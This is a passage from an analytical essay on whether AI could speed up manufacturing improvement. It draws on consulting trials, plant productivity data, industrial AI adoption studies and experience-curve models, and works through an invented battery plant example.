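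To find such opportunities, engineers need to know which components affect which others. They can record these links in a table called a design structure matrix. Basnet and Magee hoped to use these tables but found only one for a technology whose improvement rate they knew. Making one for a jet engine takes a great deal of work because it means interviewing many specialists. AI could make a first draft from drawings, manuals and records of past changes with much less work, though the draft would miss any link that nobody had yet come across.

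Physics limits how far a redesign can reduce the interactions between a product's parts. Basnet and Magee cite the engineering researcher Daniel Whitney, who compared the design of computer chips with that of machines that handle a lot of power. A chip processes information at very low power, so its designers can waste a little power to stop one part of the circuit from affecting the next. In a machine that transmits power, neighbouring parts have to match or the machine loses efficiency. High power also creates side effects such as heat and vibration, and weight limits push designers to make one part do several jobs. AI can't remove these interactions just by thinking harder about the design.

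### A jet engine, a chip and a solar module

The Rolls-Royce Trent XWB, an engine for large airliners, has 18,000 parts (Rolls-Royce, *Trent XWB in focus*), and assembling one version takes more than 6,000 steps (Rolls-Royce, 2021). Many of the parts affect one another. For example, if a casting fault leaves a turbine blade slightly out of balance, the extra vibration wears out the engine sooner.

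A solar module has few components, and they interact in simple ways, but it is complex to make. Tobias Schmidt, who studies energy technology, told Roberts in *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?* that a module needs "hundreds of manufacturing steps" and that most of the innovation took place there, for example in cutting thinner slices of silicon and handling them with less waste. He contrasts this with a stone axe, which takes perhaps five steps to make and leaves little to improve. Schmidt and his colleague Abhishek Malhotra had early, unpublished results suggesting that a product gets cheaper quickly only if it is somewhat complex to manufacture.

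This fits the model, in which the links between components slow improvement but the number of components doesn't. Schmidt suggests asking whether a change to one part forces changes to many others. A phone can use a larger battery of the same voltage, but a wind turbine with longer blades may break unless engineers also strengthen the rest of it. *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (Malhotra and Schmidt, 2020) uses this kind of complexity, and how much designs must vary by site, to explain why some energy technologies get cheaper faster than others. Haas (2022) similarly finds that uniform, modular designs are essential for high learning rates.

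How often a product is made also matters. A solar factory can try a change on the next day's modules, while the builders of a nuclear plant may have to wait for the next plant, perhaps in another country, to apply what they learned from the last. Ten times faster analysis would help the solar factory more often, because it has many more chances to act on the results.

Chips fall between the engine and the module. Their circuits are relatively easy to divide into separate parts, but each layer on the wafer is built on top of the earlier ones, and an error in one can ruin the rest. SemiAnalysis considers aircraft engines significantly simpler to manufacture than chips because they require less precision and fewer steps. AI may therefore improve a chip's design more easily than the process that makes it.

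### Whether complexity favours AI

One view is that AI should help most with complex processes because people can't keep track of them. A line with 500 steps has 124,750 pairs of steps that might affect each other, and more than 20 million groups of three. Engineers know some of these interactions well and never think about most of the others, but AI could compare the records for every pair. *Sample-efficient parameter exploration of the powder film drying process* describes a machine-learning system that took 40 experiments, about 0.1% of the possible combinations, to find good settings for a process with five variables. It argues that a person could hardly have understood how the results varied across all five, and that the advantage of machine learning grows with the number of variables.

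The study may underestimate people, since it did not test an engineer on the same task. In the gallium oxide experiments described earlier, a person nearly matched the algorithm on four settings, though with help from the algorithm's search. The study's five settings are also far fewer than a whole production line has. But the argument is probably stronger for larger processes, provided that the plant measures enough of what happens.

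The opposite view is that AI fails on complex products and processes because the important interactions appear only in the finished system. Malhotra says engineers discover many things about a nuclear plant only after building it, and then apply those lessons to the next generation. Checking more possible interactions also produces more false alarms. A 500-step line has about 125,000 pairs of steps, so a statistical check that wrongly flags one pair in a thousand would produce about 125 false alarms.

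Which view fits a product depends largely on how many units the company makes and how soon their faults show. The battery plant starts 100,000 cells a week and can tell within weeks which ones lose charge. If two steps interact badly, the records may contain thousands of examples, and AI could find the pattern long before an engineer would think to look for it.

Jet engines provide far fewer examples, and much later. During routine inspections, Rolls-Royce found signs of wear in the compressors of a small number of Trent XWB engines that had been in service for four to five years. At that point, only just over ten engines had been through their first full overhaul, in which engineers strip 1,400 of the 18,000 parts. AI might have explained the wear sooner once it appeared, and a good simulation might have predicted some of it. But any interaction the simulation left out would still have taken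 four to five years of flying to appear.

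## Putting an improvement into production

After a successful trial, the battery plant has a harder blade in one cutter and a few thousand good cells. It still has to show that the result holds in repeated batches, satisfy its customer, buy and fit blades for every cutter, and teach the operators the new routine. The times below are invented and assume that the plant does these things one after another.

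| Stage | Weeks | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the change and look for side effects | 3 | Thinking |
| Make repeat batches with the new blade | 5 | Machines and storage |
| Charge and drain the cells 1,000 times | 24 | Chemistry |
| Customer studies the results and tests sample packs | 10 | Thinking for 4 weeks, tests for 6 |
| Supplier makes and delivers the blades | 12 | The supplier's machines |
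| Fitters convert the cutters and operators retrain | 6 | Manual work and planned stops |

Putting the improvement into production takes 60 weeks, of which 7 are thinking. Tenfold faster thinking cuts this to 53.7 weeks, a speed-up by a factor of only 1.12. In the earlier example, finding the remedy took six rounds of 20 weeks each, and faster thinking sped up that search by a factor of 1.56. Finding the remedy and putting it into production together speed up by a factor of 1.38.

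The plant would save more time by ordering the blades while the cells are still ageing. That takes 12 weeks off the schedule, about twice as much as faster thinking does. But if the cells then fail, the company has paid for blades it can't use. AI could help most here by predicting from the first few weeks of ageing whether the cells will pass. If they almost certainly will, managers have a good reason to order early.

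Fitting the blades also reduces output. If the plant has ten cutters and each is out of action for two days, it loses about 20,000 good cells. A change that raises yield from 70% to 90% makes up that loss in a week, but a change worth one percentage point takes 20 weeks. If an AI system found a one-point improvement every week and each needed a similar conversion, the plant would lose two days' output in every seven. Its managers would probably save up the small changes for one planned stop, but it would then be harder to tell which change had caused any new fault. Changes to machine settings disrupt production much less, since they may not require a stop.

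Halting one assembly line can cost $300 to $500 a minute, according to Bill Good, GE Appliances' vice president of manufacturing, in NPR's 2026 report *'It can outthink me'*. At that rate, an eight-hour stop costs $144,000 to $240,000. Retraining can be quick. At the car plant that Levitt, List and Syverson studied, the second shift trained by watching the first for a week.

### Physical delays and delays set by rules

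Regulation can delay a finished improvement by months, as it does in making medicines. The FDA, the American medicines regulator, aims to act within four months on 90% of the manufacturing changes that need its approval in advance. For other changes its target is six months, but companies can make those before the review ends.

The four-month target can change, because no chemical process sets it. In 1998 the FDA's target for the same kind of change was six months, and it phased in the shorter one by 2002. But the FDA has resisted adding work within that period. When drug companies asked for more contact with reviewers during a review, it replied that this would add two months and that the main limit was time, not resources. AI might let both sides prepare questions and answers faster, but they would still have to agree on a schedule and leave reviewers time to decide.

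A company that sells in many countries may need many approvals for a single change. Pink Sheet's *Quality Officers Call For New Approaches To Reduce Global Manufacturing Change Complexity* reports data from drug companies showing that many authorities take longer than the recommended six months, and that some assessments took almost eight years. The reviews can run in parallel, so the company waits for the slowest. If each of 50 authorities independently has a 95% chance of deciding within a year, the chance that all of them do is 8%. Until all of them approve, the company has to keep making the old version for some countries or put off the change everywhere. The engineering society ISPE warns that such delays discourage companies from continuously improving the processes for approved medicines. Companies would then not submit some of the improvements that faster thinking produces.

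For a chip that helps control a car's brakes, much more of the delay could be physical. To test a change to an early step in the process, the plant would need about 24 weeks to make new wafers, package the chips and age them for 1,000 hours, however fast the customer reads the results.

Even here, people decide how much physical work is necessary, by setting a rule that 1,000 hours of ageing under heat is enough. If AI helped engineers understand the wear better, they might be able to justify a shorter test. But the customer would have to accept their argument, and a customer who would gain little from a cheaper chip but could lose a lot from a faulty one has good reason to insist on the full test.

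### New equipment and new plants

Some improvements have to wait until the company rebuilds its plant or builds a new one. A different way of coating electrodes, for example, may require a machine that is too long for the current building. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a robot factory usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, or 6 to 9 at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Refitting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert its 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles.

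Constructing the building is only part of this work. Engineers also have to install and qualify precision equipment, develop the process and prepare workers to run it, although companies can train workers during construction. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months, but a plant still has to ramp up output after trial production begins.

These estimates assume ordinary human engineers and managers, so AI could shorten the times by planning the work better and finding faults in new lines sooner. The gap between countries also suggests that physical limits account for only part of the Western figure. If a Western company could build as fast as Tesla did in Shanghai, a two-year project would take a third of the time. But if permits or a shortage of skilled builders caused the delay, faster design work would not remove it.

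Construction time limits output growth for any company that needs more factories, but it limits process improvement only when the better method requires a new plant or a major refit. The battery maker can replace its blades several times before its second factory is finished.

### An experiment with advice

Management consulting offers a partial test of what better thinking can do with the same buildings and machines. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) describes a study in which a leading international consultancy gave free advice to large cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai. The study covered 28 plants in 17 family-run firms averaging about 270 employees.

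The consultants looked at 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as recording defects by type, maintaining looms before they break and tracking stocks of yarn. Many plants already had data they weren't using. Of the plants later chosen for the full programme, 93% recorded quality defects, but only 29% monitored them daily or by type, and none had a standard system for acting on them.

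All the plants in the experiment received a month of diagnosis, ending with a detailed analysis and recommendations. Plants at randomly chosen firms also received four months of help putting the recommendations into practice. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned in 2017 to see which changes had lasted, and reported the results in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2018).

| Share of the 38 practices in use | Advice and hands-on help | Advice only |
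|---|---|---|
| Before the trial, 2008 | 25% | 28% |
| End of the trial, 2011 | 60% | 40% |
| Follow-up, 2017 | 46% | 32% |

The plants that received only advice most closely resemble a factory that buys a diagnostic report from an AI. Their use of the practices rose by 12 percentage points, compared with 38 points at the peak for plants that received hands-on help. Advice alone had some effect, since more than 100 other plants in the area showed no change on average.

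The plants with hands-on help produced 9.4% more than the advice-only plants. Their total factor productivity (output relative to all measured inputs combined) rose 16.6%. They had fewer faults and breakdowns, which raised output, and they needed less stock and fewer people to mend defective cloth. Bloom and colleagues estimate that this added about $325,000 a year to each plant's profit, roughly doubling it.

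The comparison plants had also received advice, so the 16.6% is the extra effect of the help. The trial did not measure how advice alone affected productivity. If productivity rose in proportion to the number of practices adopted, advice alone would have added 7% or 8%. That is a rough guess, because plants tended to adopt the easiest and most immediately profitable practices first.

Bloom and colleagues think the firms hadn't done all this before mainly because they lacked information. According to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, managers had often never heard of the less common practices, and didn't believe the common ones would raise profits. AI can tell a manager about unfamiliar practices very cheaply, but the advice-only plants had received that information in writing, tailored to their own operations, and still left most of the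 practices unused.

Improvements were hard to introduce partly because many directors were sceptical at first. The consultants therefore often began with simple changes to quality and stock control in one part of a factory. Once the first results were good, they extended these changes to the rest of the factory and went on to harder ones. Faster thinking would not have made those first results arrive much sooner, because the looms had to run under the new system. An AI adviser could take over some of the consultants' other work, such as adjusting procedures and answering questions every day. It might also be more patient than the consultants, who left after four months.

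### What lasted

By 2017 the plants with hands-on help had lost 40% of their gain in practices, and the advice-only plants had lost 66%. The unadjusted gap between the two groups narrowed from 20 points to 14, but after adjusting for each plant's starting point, Bloom and colleagues put the effect of the hands-on help at about 20 points in both 2011 and 2017. In the plants that had received this help, the arrival of a new plant manager explained well over half of the dropped practices. Others lapsed when directors became too busy. The practices had also spread to the same firms' other plants, which by 2017 used about as many as the plants where the consultants had worked. Few had spread between firms in the study.

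AI might help with the practices that lapsed. Plants were especially likely to drop tasks that needed a manager's attention every day, such as monitoring defects and updating charts of each loom's efficiency. Software can keep doing both when managers lose interest or leave. Plants were also likely to drop daily quality meetings. AI can prepare the agenda for these meetings, but it can't make anyone act on it.

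The firms that had received help still had an advantage after eight years. Bloom and colleagues couldn't measure total productivity again, but they counted looms per employee, which rises when looms break down less often. From this they estimated 35% higher output per worker than in the advice-only firms. The estimate is based on only 17 firms, so the true figure could be quite different.

The plants kept much of what they had gained, but judging by the number of practices they used, they did not go on improving by themselves. Every plant that had received hands-on help used more of the practices in 2011 than in 2008, but fewer in 2017 than in 2011. This happened even though the consultants had installed systems for measuring and reviewing production, which in theory should have helped the plants keep finding improvements.

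### Productivity gaps between plants

The Indian plants had a lot to gain because they started far behind. Large gaps are common in richer countries too. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) ranks the plants in each narrowly defined American manufacturing industry by total factor productivity. On average, the plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th from the same measured inputs. Studies of China and India find average ratios of more than 5.

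The gaps also last. A plant that is ahead of its industry in one year tends to keep 60% to 80% of its lead the next. At 70% a year, about half the lead remains after two years.

Some forecasts of AI's effect treat productivity gaps between plants as room for improvement, so it matters how much of those gaps advice could close. In *What Drives Differences in Management?* (2017), Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed 32,000 American plants and found that differences in management practices account for about a fifth of the spread in productivity. Research and development accounts for a similar share, and information technology for half as much.

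Because the gap is a ratio, a fifth of it is its fifth root, 1.92^(1/5), or about 1.14. If perfect advice gave the weaker plant the stronger plant's management, its output would rise by about 14% and the ratio would fall from 1.92 to 1.69. Also closing the part associated with research and development would bring the rise in output to about 30%, if the two shares don't overlap. The gain in the Indian trial was similar to the gain from management alone, at 16.6%, which would close about a quarter of the American gap but only a tenth of a gap of 5 to 1.

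These calculations may overstate the benefit of AI because they treat the statistical link between management and productivity as entirely causal, although good managers may simply prefer to work in good plants. They may also understate it, because AI could advise on matters that the survey didn't cover, such as which alloy to use for a blade.

Much of the remaining gap may reflect how productivity is measured rather than a lack of knowledge. Syverson calls total factor productivity a measure of our ignorance, because it is the part of output that the measured inputs don't explain. Researchers usually measure output by revenue, so a plant that can charge high prices looks efficient even if its methods are ordinary. Better machines and more skilled workers can also look like higher productivity if the input figures don't fully capture them.

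The data themselves are uncertain. Rotemberg and White (2021), in *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, compared what American plants reported to the Census Bureau with the edited version that researchers commonly use. Differences between plants in inputs, output and productivity are much larger in the original reports. The original reports probably exaggerate these differences, because one extra zero can make an average plant look highly productive. But editing may also remove real differences. It would therefore be risky to treat the ratio of 1.92 as a measure of how much plants could improve by copying others.

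### What AI has done in working plants

AI in a factory can disrupt the work it is meant to improve. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study, used Census Bureau data on tens of thousands of American manufacturers. The AI included machine vision for inspection and systems that learn to schedule production or predict breakdowns. It was not yet widespread in 2021, when 22.8% of plants had any AI, according to a companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Managers most often named cost and the lack of a suitable use as barriers.

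The 2025 study combines each plant's answers into an index of how much AI it uses, and compares productivity in three ways.

| Comparison | Productivity with one standard deviation more AI |
|---|---|
| Different plants in 2021, allowing for equipment, management and other technology | 1.3% lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About 2% lower |
| Plants whose use of AI depended on having the skills for it | About 44% lower |

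The last estimate is indirect. Some plant managers said a lack of AI expertise had held them back. The other plants used more AI, and McElheran and colleagues attribute the difference in productivity between the two groups to that extra use. This works only if AI expertise affects productivity in no other way, which nobody can fully test. The estimate also describes only the plants whose use of AI depended on whether they had that expertise. These were about 3% of the sample and tended to have less of their information in digital form. McElheran and colleagues don't regard 44% as typical, and a plant manager would do better to start from the smaller figures.

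All three comparisons point to an initial loss. The study also found signs of costly reorganisation. When plants used more AI, they held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and employed fewer people in the short run.

Older plants did worst. Those aged 25 or more tended to abandon some of their management practices when they adopted AI. For example, shop-floor workers less often reviewed production figures or knew the plant's targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that abandoning such practices explains about half of the older plants' productivity loss. The consultants near Mumbai had raised productivity by introducing similar practices. A plant that replaces its workers' reviews with software may therefore lose a way of finding faults that the software can't yet match.

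The average surviving firm recovered from these losses. Firms that used AI in 2017 and were still operating in 2021 had grown faster than others in sales, employment and output per worker. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity over the four years. The comparison leaves out firms that closed. McElheran and colleagues also don't know exactly when each firm adopted AI, so they can't say how long the recovery took.

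The surveys predate the spread of language models, and they don't show what an AI system that reads manuals and plans trials would do. Such a system might be easier to introduce, since it can advise an engineer without anyone rebuilding the line. But if it proposes new equipment or routines, the plant will face the same kinds of disruption as before.

GE Appliances gives a more recent and more favourable account of its own factories. At its plant in LaFayette, Georgia, cameras check each oven on the line. If a camera detects the wrong gasket, the system stops that part of the line and plays loud music until someone comes. Other software detects when a motor is running hot, so the plant can repair it before it fails. Managers start the day with an AI-generated report on likely problems and how to solve them. Good told NPR that the tools have narrowed the gap between veterans and people with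 five years' experience.

Good also estimates that each percentage point of improvement saves the company $1.5 million to $2 million a year. He doesn't say how many points came from AI, and there is no comparison with similar plants that don't use it. GE Appliances had been collecting data through cameras and sensors for more than a decade, so a plant that starts without them would probably wait longer for results.

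### Running a process better or improving it faster

Most of these gains come from running a known process closer to its best. GE Appliances' engineers already know which gasket belongs on the oven, and the camera alerts them when somebody fits the wrong one. The weaving firms already owned looms that could make good cloth, and the consultants helped keep the looms running. Such gains can be very profitable, but once a process is running at its best, further improvement requires changing the process itself. The plant's director of manufacturing operations says it is aiming for 100 rather than 97 on a performance measure. If Good's savings refer to the same measure, those last three points are worth $4.5 million to $6 million a year.

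Running a production line more steadily can also help engineers improve the process, because results are less noisy and each trial needs fewer batches, as in the chip plants Bohn studied. An AI system that keeps the line steady could therefore speed up later trials, even if it never proposes a change to the process.

Few studies measure whether this happens. To find out, researchers would need to follow similar plants with and without AI for several years, and record how many changes each plant put into production, how long each change took and how large the gain was. A single jump in productivity after a plant adopts AI isn't enough evidence, and neither is fast growth in sales, which may come from new customers or more factories.

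The Indian follow-up comes fairly close, though it concerns human advice. The firms with hands-on help had a larger advantage in looms per employee in 2017 than in 2011, which might mean that they had kept improving faster. But the sample was too small to rule out a constant advantage, and those firms had also hired more consultants in the meantime.

A company with several plants could run a better test. GE Appliances, for example, has nine major plants and can track scrap and stoppages at each workstation. It could introduce its next AI tool in a few randomly chosen plants first, then compare how quickly scrap fell in those plants and in the others over the following years. A one-time drop followed by the old trend would mean the tool had helped run the process. But if scrap kept falling faster than before, that would suggest the engineers were also improving the process faster.

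## Experience curves: a one-time gain or a lastingly faster rate

Until a company tries AI in some of its plants and not in others, forecasters can use experience curves, the longest records of improvement, which researchers have collected for dozens of products. Most of the data predate the use of AI in manufacturing, so forecasters have to decide whether AI would bring a one-time gain or make the curve steeper.

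### Measured learning rates

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) fits curves to 51 products. The table gives some of the results, converted into percentages and doubling times.

| Product | Years of data | Fall in cost per year | Years for cumulative output to double | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neoprene rubber | 13 | 2% | 46 | 63% |
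| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 1.2 | 44% |
| DRAM memory chips | 37 | 36% | 1.1 | 38% |
| PVC plastic | 22 | 6% | 4.8 | 25% |
| Solar modules | 41 | 11% | 2.2 | 23% |
| Laser diodes | 12 | 25% | 0.8 | 17% |
| Beer | 17 | 4% | 4.7 | 15% |
| Wind turbines | 19 | 4% | 1.9 | 5% |

The learning rates come from a separate fit, so they don't exactly match the other two columns. PVC has a higher learning rate than laser diodes, but laser diodes got cheaper four times as fast because their output grew much faster.

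The median learning rate for all 51 products is 34%, well above the 20% in the battery example. But the method inflates the rate for products that grow slowly. Records usually start after a product has been on sale for years, so Lafond and colleagues had to estimate how many units came before. They divided the first year's output by the growth rate of output, which gives a very large earlier total when growth is slow. Cumulative output then rises very little proportionally, so even a small fall in cost implies a high learning rate. Neoprene's rate of 63% per doubling is extrapolated from 13 years of data in which cumulative output rose by only about a fifth.

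The sample also favours products that improved, because the data come from published experience curves and Lafond and colleagues started from products whose costs had fallen significantly. Many of the figures are prices rather than costs, so a change in profit margins can look like a change in learning.

Forethought also collects figures for sectors other than hardware, energy and chemicals. It puts the number of doublings needed to halve the cost at 2 to 5 for various mostly electrical products, 2 to 10 for agriculture and 3 for the economy as a whole (a learning rate of 21%). For robots, it quotes an investment firm's figure of one doubling, but the firm does not publish its raw data.

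The most striking number in the collection is for computer chips, whose cost halved with every 0.2 doublings of cumulative research spending. The figures for agriculture and the whole economy also count research spending, not units made. If the 0.2 counted units, it would be a learning rate of 97%, but Lafond and colleagues' figures imply that halving the cost took about 1.2 doublings of units for transistors and 1.5 for memory chips. A forecast that applied 0.2 to the number of robots built would therefore be far too optimistic, unless research spending on robots grew much faster than the number of robots.

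### Why a fitted curve does not show what caused the fall

Suppose the battery maker's unit cost falls by just under 11% a year only because its suppliers keep improving their materials, and its cumulative output happens to double every two years. Cost then falls by 20% with each doubling, and the data fit Wright's law perfectly, even though the plant has learned nothing from making cells.

This happens whenever both trends are steady. If cost falls in proportion to e^(−μt) and cumulative output grows in proportion to e^(rt), where t is time in years, then

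C ∝ X^(−μ/r)

This is Wright's law with b = μ/r. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and it describes real industries well. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues examined 62 technologies and found that cumulative output grew roughly exponentially in almost every case and that the fitted values of b were close to μ/r.

Nagy and colleagues also tested six formulas by fitting each to data from before a past date and comparing its forecasts with the actual later costs. Wright's law was the most accurate, but a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of output, was almost as accurate. The two would give different forecasts if output suddenly grew faster. If the battery plant began to double its cumulative output every year instead of every two, Wright's law would predict a 20% fall in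 cost each year, while Moore's law would still predict 11%. The database had too few such cases to show which law forecasts them better.

Random variation in output doesn't help much either, because cumulative output smooths out the good and bad years. By Lafond and colleagues' formula, if annual output grows about 20% a year, the growth rate of cumulative output varies only about a third as much as the growth rate of annual output. Cumulative output therefore looks very much like a simple trend over time.

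Economies of scale are another possible cause. A plant that makes more cells can use bigger machines and buy foil more cheaply, even if nobody learns anything. One of the six formulas used only the current year's output, which measures scale rather than accumulated experience. It forecast worse than the others over short periods, which suggests that experience matters beyond scale, but it was not much worse overall. Nagy and colleagues conclude that economies of scale are important too.

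Research spending also tends to grow with output. Lafond and colleagues cite Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, who studied a large chemical producer and argued that experience raised the company's expectations of future output, which gave it more reason to pay for research. Lafond and colleagues also cite Funk and Magee, who found that some technologies improved significantly while hardly anyone was producing them.

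Finally, lower costs can cause higher output. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites the economist William Nordhaus, who showed that it is fundamentally difficult to separate learning from outside technical change with this kind of data. An invented example shows how bad the problem can be. Suppose demand for a product grows by 8% a year and rises by a further 1.5% for every 1% fall in price.

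| | No learning | Learning only |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in cost from outside advances | 5% a year | None |
| True learning rate | 0% | 20% |
| Growth in output | 15.5% a year | 15.5% a year |
| Total fall in cost | 5% a year | 5% a year |
| Learning rate fitted to the data | 20% | 20% |

These two industries look the same in data on cost and output, but AI would affect them very differently. If engineers with AI learned ten times as much from each unit, the industry in the right-hand column would gain a great deal. The one on the left would gain nothing, because it learns nothing from making units, so AI would have to speed up the outside research instead. Building extra factories would also lower costs only in the right-hand industry. Wartime orders can partly show which kind of industry is which, because governments then raise output for reasons that have little to do with cost.

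Even a real learning effect may be smaller in one factory than across its industry. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, analysed more than 4,400 rocket launches from 1960 to 2025. The average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell 21% with each doubling of cumulative payload. Within a single family of rockets, it fell only about 6% with each doubling of that family's own payload. Before 1995, costs within families rose, and the average fell only because more of the payload went up on cheaper rockets. Since then, costs within families have fallen too, but the switch to cheaper rockets has lowered the average more. An industry-wide learning rate may therefore overstate what AI could do for an existing production line.

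### Learning ten times as much from each unit

Suppose the battery plant's costs do fall because its engineers learn from making cells, at a learning rate of 20%. When cumulative output reaches X0, a cell costs $10 and the plant introduces AI. From then on, the engineers' learning efficiency (how much they learn from each cell) is ten times higher, perhaps because they analyse every measurement and choose better trials.

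Each new cell now counts as ten, but the cells already made still count as one each. The plant's effective experience is

E = X0 + 10 · (X − X0)

and its unit cost is $10 · (E/X0)^(−0.322). By the time cumulative output has doubled to 2·X0, effective experience is 11 times X0. The cost has fallen to 46% of its starting value, where the old curve would have given 80%.

The table compares this with a plant where AI instead doubles the exponent to 0.644.

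| Doublings of output since AI arrived | Old curve | Tenfold learning efficiency | Doubled exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 1 | $8.00 | $4.62 | $6.40 |
| 2 | $6.40 | $3.31 | $4.10 |
| 3 | $5.12 | $2.54 | $2.62 |
| 4 | $4.10 | $1.99 | $1.68 |
| 5 | $3.28 | $1.58 | $1.07 |
| 10 | $1.07 | $0.51 | $0.12 |

With tenfold learning efficiency, the first doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by 54%, the second by 28% and the third by 23%, and later cuts drift back towards 20%. The early cuts are large because the plant is adding new experience, worth ten times as much per cell, to a relatively small stock of old experience. Once most of the stock is new experience, effective experience again doubles only when cumulative output doubles.

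The gain lasts but stops growing. In the long run, the cost settles at 48% of what it would have been at the same output, which puts the plant 3.3 doublings of output ahead of its old curve. If output doubles every two years, that is a lead of between six and seven years.

The plant with the doubled exponent starts behind and overtakes the other when cumulative output passes nine times X0, a little over six years after AI arrives.

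The long-run gain grows slowly as learning becomes more efficient. At a learning rate of 20%, tripling learning efficiency lowers the eventual cost by 30%, a tenfold increase by 52%, and a hundredfold increase by 77%. If the true learning rate is 6%, as within families of rockets, a tenfold increase lowers the cost by only 19%.

### Whether a better learner has a steeper curve

Forethought's forecast treats the productivity increase from AI direction as a one-time gain, then applies learning rates from industries that people ran.

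The main argument for a one-time gain is that a steeper curve would require the AI's advantage in learning per unit to grow without limit, simply because the plant had made more cells. Doubling the exponent is equivalent to staying on the old curve with effective experience of X²/X0, where X is cumulative output and X0 is its level when AI arrives. Just after AI arrives, each new cell would add as much experience as two cells did before. Each would have to add as much as 20 did before when cumulative output reached 10 times X0, and as much as 2,000 at 1,000 times X0. An AI system could plausibly learn ten times as much as people from a test, but it is harder to see why that ratio should keep rising if the AI itself stays the same.

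However, greater ability often does more than reduce the number of units needed to reach a given cost by a constant factor. If rich parents paid a group of ten-year-olds to run a robot company, the one-time view implies that the children might need to build ten times as many robots as professional engineers to reach the same cost, but would eventually reach it. In reality, they would probably never make a working robot, or their costs would stop falling while still very high. If adults have more than a constant-factor advantage over children, AI may have the same kind of advantage over adults.

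The children may instead improve at the usual rate for a while and then stop because the remaining problems are beyond them. Human engineers may eventually stop too, at a much lower cost than the children reached, while AI continues down the same curve. AI would then have a lower limit on cost rather than a steeper slope. A company would notice little difference until its human engineers got stuck, but the difference would matter a great deal after that.

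Knowledge gained elsewhere can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to make something that works. Modern engineers can calculate how much weight a rope bridge will bear and build one that works the first time. A society without physics or precise measurement might build a similar bridge only after a thousand failures. The engineers would then need about a thousandth as many attempts because of what they already knew, including the scientific method. AI might bring a comparable advantage to factories by applying what it has learned in one industry to another.

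But the rope bridge is a favourable case, because existing physics covers the whole problem. Intel's engineers could not have predicted from any theory available to them that the length of a cooling hose mattered. The advantage also need not keep growing. Once engineers can calculate loads, they use the same methods for every bridge, so the rope bridge example is as consistent with a huge one-time gain as with a steeper curve.

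Whether AI brings a one-time gain or a lastingly faster rate depends partly on why experience curves flatten. If people make less progress per unit because a mature process becomes too complicated for them to follow, AI could be less affected, and the curve would have a higher exponent. If progress slows because successful changes are objectively rarer, AI faces the same scarcity. In the model by McNerney and colleagues, the links between components make successes rarer for everyone, and AI would change the exponent only by improving the quality of new ideas or by simplifying the design.

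### Plateaus

A cost can also stop falling because the current method has reached its limits. For most of human history, firewood probably stayed about as hard to obtain no matter how much people had cut, until they began logging with machines. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) uses "experience curve" for any plot of cost against cumulative output, and "Wright's law" only for the hypothesis that the plot follows a power law. Under these definitions, a cost that plateaus still has an experience curve but does not follow Wright's law.

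Suppose that $3 of the battery cell's $10 cost pays for lithium and other materials, which the plant can neither use less of nor buy more cheaply. The other $7 falls by 20% with each doubling of output, so after ten doublings the cell costs $3.75. With tenfold learning efficiency it would cost $3.36, or 10% less. The difference was 52% when there was no fixed materials cost. If AI found a chemistry with materials worth $1, and the other costs were the same, the cell would cost $1.75 after ten doublings even at the old learning efficiency.

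For a mature product, finding a new method may therefore be worth much more than learning faster about the old one. A new method would also give the AI an unlimited advantage in learning per unit, because people using the old chemistry would never reach $1.75 however many cells they made. That advantage comes from removing the floor, not from a higher exponent. How often AI can remove the floor depends on research into new materials and designs, which must go through their own tests and qualification.

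### What a lasting acceleration would need

If the experience curve keeps its exponent, costs can keep falling at a faster rate only if experience keeps growing at a faster rate. One way for this to happen is for output to grow faster. Denain and Rivière put the average doubling time of robot production at about three years. If cumulative output doubles at the same pace and the learning rate is 20%, costs fall by 7% a year. With a doubling time of one year, they would fall by 20% a year, even though engineers learned no more from each robot. AI could contribute by helping companies build factories faster, or by making products cheap enough to attract more buyers. This works only if higher output causes costs to fall, and only until buyers have as many robots as they want.

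The other way is for learning efficiency to keep rising. If the battery plant's output and its learning efficiency both double every two years, effective experience soon quadruples every two years. Cost then falls by 20% a year instead of 11%. AI models have improved quickly enough to make this plausible for a time. But each test contains limited information, and once an AI system extracts nearly all of it, later models can learn much more only by choosing better tests or using better instruments.

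A long series of improvements could look just like a steeper experience curve. If learning efficiency doubled every two years for 20 years, it would rise about a thousandfold. A plot of cost against output over that period would show an exponent about twice the old one, and the true exponent would become visible only after the improvements ended. For most factories, the difference would not matter to the owners within the factory's life.

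If the exponent of the experience curve rises, improvement stays faster even if output and learning efficiency grow no faster than before. A single permanent change, such as reducing the number of links between the steps of a process, would be enough to raise the exponent.

### Evidence that could tell them apart

The clearest comparison would be between new plants that make the same product, some with AI from the first day and some without. If AI makes learning ten times as efficient, costs in the AI plants would soon fall to about half those in the others at the same cumulative output, and stay there. If AI doubles the exponent, the gap would widen with every doubling of cumulative output. New plants are useful because their cumulative output doubles often. Going from 1,000 cells to a million takes ten doublings, which the battery plant would complete in about ten weeks at its current rate.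 Costs also fall during those weeks because the machines are no longer half idle, so scrap per cell would be a better measure than cost.

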